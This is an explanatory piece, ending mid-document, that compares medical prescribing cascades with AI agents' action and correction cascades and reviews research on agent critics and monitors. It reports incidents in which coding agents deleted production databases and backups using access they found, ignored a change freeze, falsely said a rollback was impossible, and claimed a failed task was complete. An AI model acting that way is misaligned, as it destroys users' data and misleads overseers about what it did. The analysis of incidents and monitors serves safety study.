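These records list drugs and dates but not the reasons for prescribing. *An examination of three prescribing cascades in a cohort of older adults*, a study of people with dementia, counts a cascade when a diuretic follows a calcium channel blocker within 180 days. In that cohort, 16.0% of people received a calcium channel blocker at some point and 22.1% received a diuretic. If the two prescriptions were unrelated, about 3.5% of the cohort would still have received both, some of them in that order and within 180 days.

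### Why the second prescriber misses the cause

The physician who prescribes the diuretic can't tell from the swollen ankles alone what caused them. Older patients often have conditions that produce the same symptom, and Rochon and Gurwitz point out that physicians can also attribute a side effect to aging. *Prescribing cascades in community-dwelling adults*, the protocol for a systematic review, gives the example of dementia drugs that can cause incontinence. A physician may take the incontinence as a sign of worsening dementia and prescribe a bladder drug. The protocol adds that prescribing the second drug may be appropriate if the dementia drug noticeably helps the patient, so some prescribing cascades are worth accepting.

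The numbers also make the error hard to spot. If the link between painkillers and blood pressure treatment is causal, and the odds ratio of 1.66 is close to a ratio of risks, then the painkiller accounts for

$$\frac{1.66-1}{1.66}\approx 40\%$$

of the cases in which a painkiller user starts a blood pressure drug. The other 60% would have started one anyway. A physician who never suspects the painkiller is therefore right more often than not, and gets little feedback when wrong, because the new drug lowers the blood pressure in either case. For metoclopramide and levodopa the same calculation attributes about two thirds of cases to the first drug.

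A delay can also make the connection hard to see. Swelling that depends on how long the patient has taken a drug may appear months after the prescription, and the physician who sees it may not be the one who prescribed the drug.

### A write that times out

An agent seems to have one advantage over the second prescriber, because its trajectory usually contains its earlier actions. But the trajectory doesn't always show what those actions did.

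Suppose a company asks an agent to order 40 chairs through a supplier's website. The agent submits the order and the supplier's server stores it, but the reply takes more than 30 seconds, so the program that runs the agent stops waiting and prints "request timed out". The agent would see the same message if the order had never arrived. It submits the order again, and this time gets a confirmation.

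The agent then lists the company's orders to check its work and finds two, for 80 chairs in total. Nobody asked it to deal with duplicates, but leaving both would be wrong, so it cancels the older one. The supplier's billing system has already attached the invoice to that order, so the payment fails and the agent starts to edit billing records.

This is an action cascade, because each step after the retry deals with a real problem that an earlier step created. Like the swollen ankles, the timeout message has two possible causes, and the right response to one does harm if the other is the actual cause.

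Repeated retries make matters worse. If a fraction $r$ of timed-out requests actually succeeded, then $k$ timeouts followed by one confirmed request leave on average

$$1+kr$$

copies. With $r=0.5$ and three timeouts, that is 2.5 orders where the company wanted one. The agent could avoid most of this by looking for the order before it tries again. The supplier could avoid it by accepting an identifier with each order and ignoring a second request that carries the same one.

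Some programs automatically retry failed requests without reporting the retry to the model. If a retry places a second order, the trajectory shows one request but two orders, and the agent is in much the same position as a physician who doesn't know what else the patient is taking.

### Changes that break earlier code

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, measured how often language models break working code while adding to it, which programmers call a regression. For each of 542 short Python tasks, they gave every model the same eight requests. The model first wrote a function, then added checks for invalid input, support for numbers written as text, caching (storing results for reuse) and a new feature. It then reorganized the code into a class, added logging and made the algorithm faster. After every request, the researchers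 reran the original function's tests.

All six models did worse after the eighth request than after the first, with between 40% and 73% of tasks, depending on the model, passing fewer tests. DeepSeek-V3 held up best, with its average pass rate falling from 87.6% to 75.8%. GPT-4o fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B from 76.1% to 31.6%. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

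For five of the six models, the largest loss came at the second or third request, which covered invalid input and numbers written as text. Ma and colleagues labeled 384 failures by hand. In 29%, the new checks rejected input that the function was supposed to accept, and in another 27%, new logic contradicted old logic. A smaller share, about 21%, involved an earlier requirement that was lost or only partly retained. Most failures were therefore side effects in the medical sense, where a change made for one purpose interfered with something else.

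The damage was not itself a cascade, because the eight requests were fixed in advance and the models never saw the test results. The situation resembles that of a patient who takes eight drugs for eight separate complaints while nobody checks for side effects. A cascade would begin when an agent noticed the failures and started repairing them.

Ma and colleagues then tried two remedies with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. One was a written reminder of all earlier requests. The other compared the test results with those from the previous request. If the results had got worse, the model received the last good version of the code and one more chance to make the change. The average pass rates after the eighth request were:

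| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 75.8% | 31.6% |
| Reminder | 80.1% | 35.8% |
| Return to the last good version | 87.9% | 47.3% |
| Both | 87.0% | 42.3% |

Returning to the last good version also cut the share of tasks with a net loss from 43.2% to 12.5% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 72.9% to 54.8% for Llama. It needed few retries, averaging about one per task for DeepSeek-V3 and a little over two for Llama.

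The DeepSeek-V3 result somewhat overstates the remedy's benefit, because in that run the model scored 3.5 points higher on the first request, before the remedy could have had any effect. The same tests triggered retries and produced the final score, and they covered only the original function, so a retry that left out the caching could pass them all. Ma and colleagues also did not try the obvious alternative of showing the model the failed tests and asking it to repair the broken version. The experiment therefore shows that checking and going back helps, but not that it works better than patching.

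There is still good reason to expect that undoing the change that caused a problem would work better than patching it. A patch keeps that change and adds another, like prescribing a diuretic for swelling caused by a calcium channel blocker. Undoing the change removes the cause, like stopping the calcium channel blocker. This is an inference from the medical case, and it won't always apply to agents because some changes to live systems leave no earlier version to go back to.

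### Four incidents

In four widely reported cases, coding agents destroyed their users' data. The cases became news because of the damage, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But the reports are detailed enough to establish the order of events, which shows that only one of the four was clearly an action cascade.

One such cascade happened at DataTalks.Club, a site for data engineering courses, on February 26, 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the site's founder, Grigorev, describes how he was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems and records what it has built in a list called the state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although the agent had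 advised him to keep them separate.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped the run, but some duplicates already existed, so he asked the agent to find and delete them. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then reported that it could not finish the job item by item and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead.

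The command deleted the whole platform, including the database with two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups. AWS staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support plan to get a quick answer, and the upgrade added about 10% to his bill.

This fits the definition of an action cascade because the cleanup was needed only because of the duplicates, and `terraform destroy` was a response to trouble with the cleanup. Grigorev took several of the steps himself, and he accepts the blame. *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him, describes "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions", which could also describe the care of Rothberg's father.

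Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the deletion. By Grigorev's account, the state file that the agent replaced would have listed only the new items, so the same command with that file would probably have spared the course platform. Restoring the missing file was a sensible way to correct the original mistake, but it made the platform vulnerable.

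PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its database on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in the company's test environment. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and with a single command deleted the volume, which held the live database.

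The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental companies had no records. PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours (Euronews, 2026). Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The restored database lacked the newest clients, whom the payment system was still billing, and he expected it to take weeks to reconcile the two. He wrote this before Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab announced the recovery on Railway's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware also reported it.

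The deletion was a single bad action. The agent responded to an obstacle in a way that was far out of proportion, but there is no sign that it had caused the obstacle or that it went on to repair the damage. People caused the later chain, in which an old backup led to mismatched accounts and then to weeks of reconciliation.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing an agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. It then told him that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin was able to recover the data.

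It is not publicly known what the agent was doing just before it deleted the database. The only sign of an obstacle is its later statement that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. If one of its earlier actions had caused the empty results, this was an action cascade, but no source reports that, so on the available evidence it was a single bad action. The agent's false advice that the database could not be restored could easily have started a cascade, though, because Lemkin would have begun rebuilding the database if he had believed it.

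Also in July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta tried out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, by asking it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed to create the new folder and then move the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Gupta's own post is no longer online, but Vanlightly, who read the transcript, recounts in *Remediation* that the agent moved the files one after another to a place that did not exist, saw that the original folder was empty and announced that this part of the task was complete.

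The moves had overwritten all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Gupta asked the agent to undo the operation, but it looked for files in a folder that had never existed, and its attempts failed. None of the reports mentions a recovery.

The deletions do not fit the definition of a cascade used here, although Vanlightly describes them as cascading. The agent had planned all the file moves in advance, and none was a response to trouble caused by the one before. A single unnoticed failure spread through the rest of the plan. The agent reacted to a problem it had created only when it tried to undo the damage, and those attempts are not known to have destroyed anything more.

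After the Replit and PocketOS deletions, the users asked the agents to explain themselves, and the press widely quoted the replies as confessions. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. A model asked to explain its behavior generates text that fits the question and the transcript, and it has no separate record of why it chose a command. Other evidence can confirm which command the agent ran or which written rule it broke, but not whether it panicked. Replit's agent was also wrong about the rollback, a much simpler matter than its own motives.

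### What limited or enlarged the harm

All four agents technically had permission to do what they did. The token that the PocketOS agent found was created to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest route produced the broadest one. Either way, the agent's mistake in the test environment could affect the live one. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a later case in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

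Agents act so quickly that people have no chance to intervene. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Care cascades usually take days or months, which gives patients and physicians time to reconsider, as Rothberg's father briefly did.

But having time to intervene doesn't help much if the person watching doesn't see the danger. The DataTalks.Club cascade lasted about an hour, and Grigorev was watching. He stopped the agent when it was creating duplicates, which was fairly harmless, but let it continue when it was about to delete the platform, because the explanation sounded right. Abdelwahab claims that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. He offers no data, and the agent in his own company's case appears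 to have stopped after one command, but his description fits the DataTalks.Club case well.

Backups made the greatest difference to how the incidents ended. At DataTalks.Club the automatic backups disappeared along with the database. At PocketOS they seemed to disappear too, because Railway's system marked them as deleted when it deleted the volume. In both cases the data survived because the hosting company held a copy that neither the customer nor the agent could reach. Neither customer had known about it, so the recovery depended a lot on luck. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform, restores one every day to check that it works, and runs every Terraform command himself.

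Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by a program took effect immediately. At least one other customer had lost a database this way earlier that month (*Postgress volume lost*, Railway forum thread, 2026). After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those commands (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

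The delay can have a side effect of its own. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway user meirelon complained that deletions reported as successful had no effect. The deletions had worked, but the volumes stayed visible during the 48-hour delay, so the user thought they had failed and kept repeating the command. Deleting the same volume twice does no harm, but an agent that saw the same list might go on to look for a more powerful command.

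## When monitoring and correction cause further intervention

A supervisor who checks more often will see more signs of trouble, including many that would have led to no harm. Randomized trials in obstetrics have measured how much extra treatment this causes by comparing women whose caregivers monitored them closely with similar women who were monitored less closely.

### Closer monitoring during pregnancy

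In *Avoiding the Unintended Consequences of Growth in Medical Care* (1999), Fisher and Welch collected studies in which additional care appeared to do harm. One was *Monitoring women at risk for preterm labor* (1998), a trial of 2,422 women with risk factors for an early birth. All the women received education. One group also had weekly contact with a nurse, another had daily contact, and a third had daily contact and a home monitor that recorded contractions.

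| Result | Weekly contact | Daily contact | Daily contact and monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Births before 35 weeks | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Unscheduled visits to an obstetrician, per woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Women who received drugs to hold off labor | 12% | 14% | 19% |

The closest monitoring nearly doubled unscheduled visits and raised drug use by more than half, but just as many babies were born early. Daily contact with a nurse accounted for over half of the extra visits, so the effect did not depend on a device. Fisher and Welch report that the drugs had adverse effects in 7% of the women who took them. About 70 more women per 1,000 took the drugs in the monitor group than in the weekly group, so about five more per 1,000 would have had adverse effects.

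Later evidence is more favorable to home monitors. Cochrane's *Monitoring pregnant women at home for detecting preterm labour* pools 13 trials. Women with a monitor averaged about half an unscheduled visit more than women without one and were 21% more likely to receive the drugs, but their babies were 23% less likely to need intensive care. In the trials at low risk of bias, neither the drug result nor the intensive-care result was statistically clear, though the estimate for the drugs hardly changed (22% instead of 21%) and mainly became less precise.

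Fisher and Welch also describe a trial of 1,396 hospital patients with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some received a structured discharge and 70% more follow-up visits, meant to keep them out of the hospital, but readmissions rose by 36%. Some readmissions may have been for serious problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but mortality also tended to rise, so this poorly explains the whole increase.

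### Continuous monitoring during labor

During labor, staff can listen to the baby's heart at intervals, typically every 15 minutes at first and every five later, or use a cardiotocograph, a machine that continuously records the heartbeat and the mother's contractions. Monitoring is meant to find babies who are short of oxygen so that staff can deliver them quickly. Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues (2017) reviewed 13 trials with over 37,000 women in *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*. Twelve of the trials compared the two methods.

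| Outcome, per 1,000 births | Listening at intervals | Continuous monitoring | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cesarean sections | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) |
| Births with forceps or vacuum | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) |
| Seizures in the newborn | 3 | 1 | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) |
| Deaths around birth | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) |

Continuous monitoring halved the risk of seizures (the reduction looks slightly larger in the table because of rounding). This is the best-supported result, with moderate-quality evidence, compared with low-quality evidence on cesareans and deaths. On these figures, there were roughly 15 additional cesareans for each seizure prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the seizures cause lasting damage, which the trials can't establish. Cerebral palsy was no less common with continuous monitoring, but only two trials measured it and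 the estimate is very imprecise. Most of the trials are old, and one from 1985, with almost 13,000 women, dominates the review.

False alarms probably account for a large part of the extra operations. According to a study that Alfirevic and colleagues cite, the patterns that staff regard as warning signs have a false-positive rate as high as 99.8% as predictors of cerebral palsy. Caregivers also interpret the same trace differently from one another, and one caregiver may interpret it differently on another day. Many see the trace as evidence that protects them from lawsuits, and internists also gave protection from lawsuits as a reason for following up incidental findings.

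Adding a second test to filter out false alarms has not solved the problem so far. *Effectiveness of intrapartum fetal surveillance to improve maternal and neonatal outcomes* (Al Wattar, Honess and colleagues, 2021) compared methods across 33 trials. Listening at intervals led to 17% fewer emergency cesareans than continuous monitoring alone, and 29% fewer than continuous monitoring combined with blood samples from the baby's scalp. No method reduced deaths, intensive-care admissions or the number of babies with overly acidic blood. The comparison did not cover seizures, so it does not contradict the benefit that Alfirevic and colleagues found.

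Monitoring can also lead directly to more monitoring. Many hospitals record a trace of about 20 minutes when a woman in labor arrives, even if her pregnancy is low-risk. In *Revisiting the Value of Admission Cardiotocography in Term Pregnancies*, Tome, Lovers and colleagues (2025) reviewed five trials in which 21.5% to 32% of these traces were abnormal. Women who had an admission trace were 23% more likely to go on to continuous monitoring than women whose caregivers only listened on arrival. Cesareans did not clearly increase (the estimate is 9% more, with an interval from 14% fewer to 37% more).

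### A critic that interrupts agents

Vasudev and colleagues at the company Writer measured a similar tradeoff in AI agents. They trained a small language model as a critic on 7,636 steps from agent runs, each labeled with the final outcome of its run. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a random step from a failing run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. A critic more than twenty times as large did no better.

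Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents, built on the models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, on three benchmarks. HotPotQA (100 tasks) consists of questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA (30 tasks) requires web searches and other tools, and ALFWorld (202 tasks) consists of household chores in a simulated home. On each task, an agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions. The researchers tested both rollbacks and warnings, as described above, with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities calibrated to match observed failure rates more closely, which gave four variants. Most results are averages over three repetitions.

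Each agent also did the same tasks without the critic, so every task falls into one of four groups:

| Without the critic | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | $A$ | $C$ (recovery) |
| Succeeds | $B$ (disruption) | $D$ |

Let $N$ be the number of tasks and $p=(A+C)/N$ the share that the agent fails on its own. The recovery rate $r=C/(A+C)$ is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and the disruption rate $d=B/(B+D)$ is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

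$$\frac{C-B}{N}=p\,r-(1-p)\,d.$$

This is positive when $pr>(1-p)d$. Adding $pd$ to both sides gives $p(r+d)>d$, so intervention helps only if

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

If the critic recovers failing runs at the same rate as it disrupts successful ones, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time. The condition is the same as for repeated bug fixing, with recovery in place of repair and disruption in place of damage.

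The success rates were:

| Benchmark | Agent | Without the critic | With the critic, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Qwen | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
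| ALFWorld | GLM | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant improved on the agent working alone. With rollbacks based on the raw probabilities, MiniMax fell 26 points on HotPotQA, from 64.0% to 38.0%, which is the paper's headline figure. The share of tasks it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because repeated rollbacks used up its steps. On GAIA it lost 30 points or more, though 30 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

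One example in the paper shows a complete correction cascade. The agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*, and it immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened at step 0, so the agent ran a search. The search triggered another intervention at step 2, and this continued until the agent ran out of steps without submitting its original answer.

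When the critic chose to intervene seems to have mattered little. In one comparison with Qwen on HotPotQA, the agent solved 57% of tasks with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system intervened equally often but at random moments. Success fell to 41.7% when the system intervened at random on half of all steps. Differences of less than about five points could be chance, and the same critic setting scored 54.7% in the main experiment. The critic may therefore be somewhat better than random timing, but the agent still did worse with it than with no intervention.

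### Why an accurate critic did harm

A high AUROC means that the critic ranks risky steps above safe ones, but it doesn't measure how many safe steps exceed the threshold for intervening. Even after calibration, MiniMax received an average of 2.71 interventions per task. Since the maximum was three per task, at least 90% of its tasks must have had at least one, including most of those it would have solved alone. The critic also judges one step after another, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a run, as it does with repeated medical tests.

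Vasudev and colleagues calculated that if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. They conclude that better prediction would help little and that the real difficulty is how agents respond to correction. This is convincing as a claim about gains, but accuracy matters a great deal for avoiding harm. For MiniMax, perfect prediction would have turned a loss of 26 points into a gain of 4.

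The agents responded differently to similar numbers of interventions. Without calibration, GLM received 2.50 interventions per task and MiniMax received 2.78. The rollbacks left GLM's success rate on HotPotQA unchanged, while MiniMax's fell by 26 points.

Vasudev and colleagues suggest letting the agent run twice without interruption and choosing the better result. Always choosing the better run would add 6.7 to 11 points on HotPotQA, more than perfectly aimed interventions would. It is unknown whether a real critic can choose that well. Their own attempt gained 1.5 points with GLM and lost 2.6 with Qwen, but the two runs differed on only 11 and 8 tasks, respectively.

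### What the pilot predicted

The paper recommends estimating $p$, $r$ and $d$ on a small sample before turning a critic on. In its own pilot, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks and failed about 89% of them. The recovery rate was about 0.12 and the disruption rate about 0.56, so the threshold was

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56}\approx 0.82.$$

The failure rate was above this, and the formula gives a gain of

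$$0.89\times0.12-0.11\times0.56\approx 0.045,$$

or about 4.5 points. Rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot. However, this close match is not evidence for the formula, which only rearranges the counts from which $p$, $r$ and $d$ were calculated and therefore has to reproduce the pilot's own result, apart from rounding.

The percentages fit 150 runs, or three per task, of which 16 succeeded without the critic. The critic would then have recovered 16 failing runs and disrupted 9 successful ones. If those are the true counts, the agent succeeded too rarely for the critic to have reduced the total number of successes, because even disrupting all 16 would only have canceled out the recoveries.

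The full set of 202 tasks is a better test than the pilot. All four variants improved Qwen's success rate, by 1.1 to 2.8 points, which is the same direction as in the pilot but a smaller effect. The 2.8-point gain came from warnings and was statistically significant (p = 0.014 in a one-sided test). Vasudev and colleagues treat it only as evidence of direction, because their design could reliably detect only changes of about four points or more.

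### Figures that contradict each other

The paper defines a cascade by cause and effect, much as this reference does. But its summary of one Qwen run counts the tasks with at least three interventions, 78 out of 100, which does not show that any intervention caused the next. A critic that fired at random on 30% of steps, regardless of what happened before, would still fire three or more times in 87% of 15-step runs. To test whether one intervention leads to another, researchers would have to continue from the same point both with and without an intervention. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses paired runs of this kind to measure how often a recovery step rescues a run and how often it harms one.

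Another table in the paper gives GLM a cascade rate of 91% and an average of 1.3 interventions per task, Qwen 91% and 2.5, and MiniMax 96% and 3.1. If 91% of tasks had at least three interventions, the average over the same tasks would be at least 2.7, so the figures for GLM and Qwen must be based on some other count. The average for MiniMax is above the maximum of three.

The recovery and disruption rates have a more serious problem. The paper pools them over HotPotQA and GAIA for each agent, and they should therefore roughly predict what happened on each benchmark:

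| Agent | Pooled $r$ | Pooled $d$ | Benchmark | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| GLM | 0.25 | 0.15 | HotPotQA | −3.1 | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| GLM | 0.25 | 0.15 | GAIA | +11.2 | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| Qwen | 0.17 | 0.22 | HotPotQA | −5.2 | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| Qwen | 0.17 | 0.22 | GAIA | +9.6 | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| MiniMax | 0.12 | 0.35 | HotPotQA | −18.1 | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| MiniMax | 0.12 | 0.35 | GAIA | −9.9 | −34.5 to −30.0 |

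For GLM and Qwen on GAIA, the pooled rates predict a clear gain, yet every variant lowered success. For MiniMax, they predict much less harm than occurred. This may be because the rates differ between benchmarks, but the underlying counts also look wrong. They imply that MiniMax failed 74% of tasks without the critic, although it failed only 36% on HotPotQA and 53% on GAIA. The paper also reports that, with MiniMax, the critic disrupted 7.3 tasks for each one it recovered, but the table lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries.

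The main finding still holds because the success rates do not depend on any of these counts. MiniMax lost at least 21 points on HotPotQA in each of the three repetitions and with each of the four variants, a result far too consistent to be chance. The formula is also arithmetically correct, provided that all three rates come from the same agent and the same kind of task. Vasudev and colleagues warn against applying the rates to other kinds of task. The cascade rates and the 7.3 figure are not usable, and it remains unknown how often the critic's interventions caused further ones.

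### The case against early intervention

Vasudev and colleagues report that every disruption on HotPotQA came from an intervention at step 0 or 1, in a run where the agent alone would have succeeded almost immediately. They recommend banning interventions before step 2 and estimate that this recovers two to three points.

In many of these runs, the critic intervened after the agent had already given its final answer. In one, the agent was asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" or a Westerner, and it correctly answered "gweilo" at step 0. After three interventions it gave the answer in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. The rule may not apply to long tasks, because an agent that needs fifty steps to repair a program has barely started at step 1.

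The paper's tests of a stricter rule, which allowed interventions only after step 5, had mixed results. If all the harm came from steps 0 and 1, this rule should have removed it. Qwen solved 53% of HotPotQA tasks under the rule, four percentage points fewer than without the critic, though the difference could be due to chance. On ALFWorld, where Qwen usually failed, the rule removed the benefit of intervening. Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with only late rollbacks, compared with 5.8% without the critic and 6.9 to 7.9% with rollbacks at any step. Waiting protects an agent that is usually right from the start, but it can deprive a struggling agent of help it needs.

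*RIPPLE* (2026) tested how critiques affect recovery in coding agents. It continued runs from exactly the same point, with the same files and remaining budget, and varied only the critique inserted there. A critique with a specific diagnosis and a direction for the repair raised the recovery rate over the next eight turns by 23.1 percentage points, compared with no critique. A generic critique of the same length and style added only 2.2 points, and a critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered recovery by 14.2 points and broke more tests that had been passing. Delaying the critique lowered recovery by 16.9 points.

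These results are compatible with those on HotPotQA if what matters is whether there is a fault to correct. The agent in *RIPPLE* received a diagnosis of a problem in the code, whereas the critic on HotPotQA often objected to a correct answer without identifying a fault. A better rule might be to wait until the supervisor can name a specific fault, then intervene promptly. This is an inference from two quite different experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

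### Corrections that say what is wrong

Vasudev and colleagues used a critic whose warnings stated only that the agent's action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider. They also tried having the agent's own model add an explanation to the warning. On HotPotQA, this raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% without a critic, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. However, their published template for these messages contains only a failure probability and a request to think again, so the explanations may not have been very specific.

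Agents seem to recover from errors more often when they get a precise diagnosis, but they often still fail. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), agents recovered in 37.0% of familiar cases and 29.3% of unfamiliar ones when the critic told them exactly which detail of their tool call was wrong. The reported improvements imply recovery rates of about 24% and 20% with a less specific intervention.

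Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, ran a much larger experiment with stronger agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not replicate the critic study, because no critic predicted failure. The experiment compared two kinds of correction. The first showed the agent any execution errors, such as a failed command, and allowed up to three retries. The second added a single request for the agent to revise its work, without any information about whether the work was right.

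In 96 comparisons across models, benchmarks and added instructions, showing the models the errors never lowered the average score by at least five points and hardly changed the typical amount of text they processed. The blind revision doubled that amount but improved the score by at least five points in only seven comparisons. These are averages, so showing the errors may still have worsened results on individual tasks.

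An execution error is evidence of something that has already happened, while a critic's warning is a forecast that may be wrong. This probably explains much of the difference in harm. Jin and colleagues also found that a visible error made recovery more likely. They examined tasks that their weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, had failed when it could not see its errors and retry. Once it could, on questions that required searching Wikipedia, it recovered from 24.2% of the failures in which the record showed an error, but only 1.5% of the others. On spreadsheet tasks the gap was small, at 21.5% against 17.4%. In one coding benchmark, however, the agent saw errors in at least 70% of its runs and repaired at most 2% of them, because the test results did not indicate what to fix.

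### Alarms that stay on

A monitor can also intervene repeatedly because of how it tracks past events, even if the agent does nothing new to provoke it. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested a monitor that calculates a "frustration" score from an agent's actions. The score simulates how a human developer might feel and does not measure anything inside the model. It rises when the agent runs into trouble, and the monitor calls for a pause whenever the score is at least 0.7.

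In five recorded coding runs, the score rose above 0.7 between the 12th and 21st action and stayed above that level until the end. This trigger and two similar ones fired on 39 to 83% of all actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents showing no sign of recovery, but later published a correction. The score should have faded over time, but the software treated every action as if no time had passed since the last one. The monitor also had no rule that could detect a recovery, although the agents' written reasoning contained signs of one in 21 of 218 steps. The alarm would therefore have stayed on whatever the agents did after it tripped.

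Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, repeated the test on 20 runs with the fading switched on. The score has a resting level of 0.1, and the part above that level halves every 150 seconds. If an agent takes one action every $\Delta t$ seconds, its troubles have to add at least

$$(0.7-0.1)\left(1-2^{-\Delta t/150}\right)$$

per action to keep the score at 0.7. That comes to about 0.004 for an action every 1.5 seconds and 0.145 for one every minute. The recorded runs added between 0.015 and 0.036 per action on average, so the alarm should stay on for fast agents and remain silent for slow ones. This is what happened. With gaps of one second or less, the alarm tripped in all 20 runs and never switched off, while with gaps of a minute it tripped in only one.

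A small test agent took a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, which is fast enough to keep the alarm on. According to later work that Modgil cites, production agents with stronger models act more slowly, and in their shorter sessions the monitor gathered too little evidence to set off the alarm. The monitor can therefore be useless for both kinds of agent.

One remedy is to trigger an alarm only when the score rises past the threshold, and to allow another only after the score has fallen well below it. This version fired at most three times per run. Modgil replayed recorded runs, so the alarms had no effect on the agents. In a live system like that of Vasudev and colleagues, an alarm that stayed on could use up all three interventions in three consecutive actions. A count of tasks with three interventions would then include an apparent cascade in which no intervention had caused the next.

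Reducing the number of alarms does not necessarily improve their timing. Modgil had three people mark where they would have intervened in one run of 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, with none marked by all three. Their agreement was barely better than chance, although a single run is very little evidence. Caregivers also disagree when they read fetal heart traces. The obstetric trials could compare outcomes for mothers and babies in each group, so they did not have to decide which individual alarms were right.

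## How medicine measures cascades and how often it finds them

Running a randomized trial of every routine test is impractical, so most studies of care cascades use billing records. These records show which tests, visits and operations a patient had and when, but seldom why. If a patient has an ultrasound of the heart two weeks after an abnormal electrocardiogram, the first test may have prompted the second, or the patient may have needed the ultrasound anyway. Researchers therefore count the events in a group that had the first test and subtract the number they would expect without it, based on a similar group that did not have the test. They attribute the remaining events to the first test. This estimate applies to the group as a whole and doesn't show which patients' care the test changed.

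### Electrocardiograms before cataract surgery

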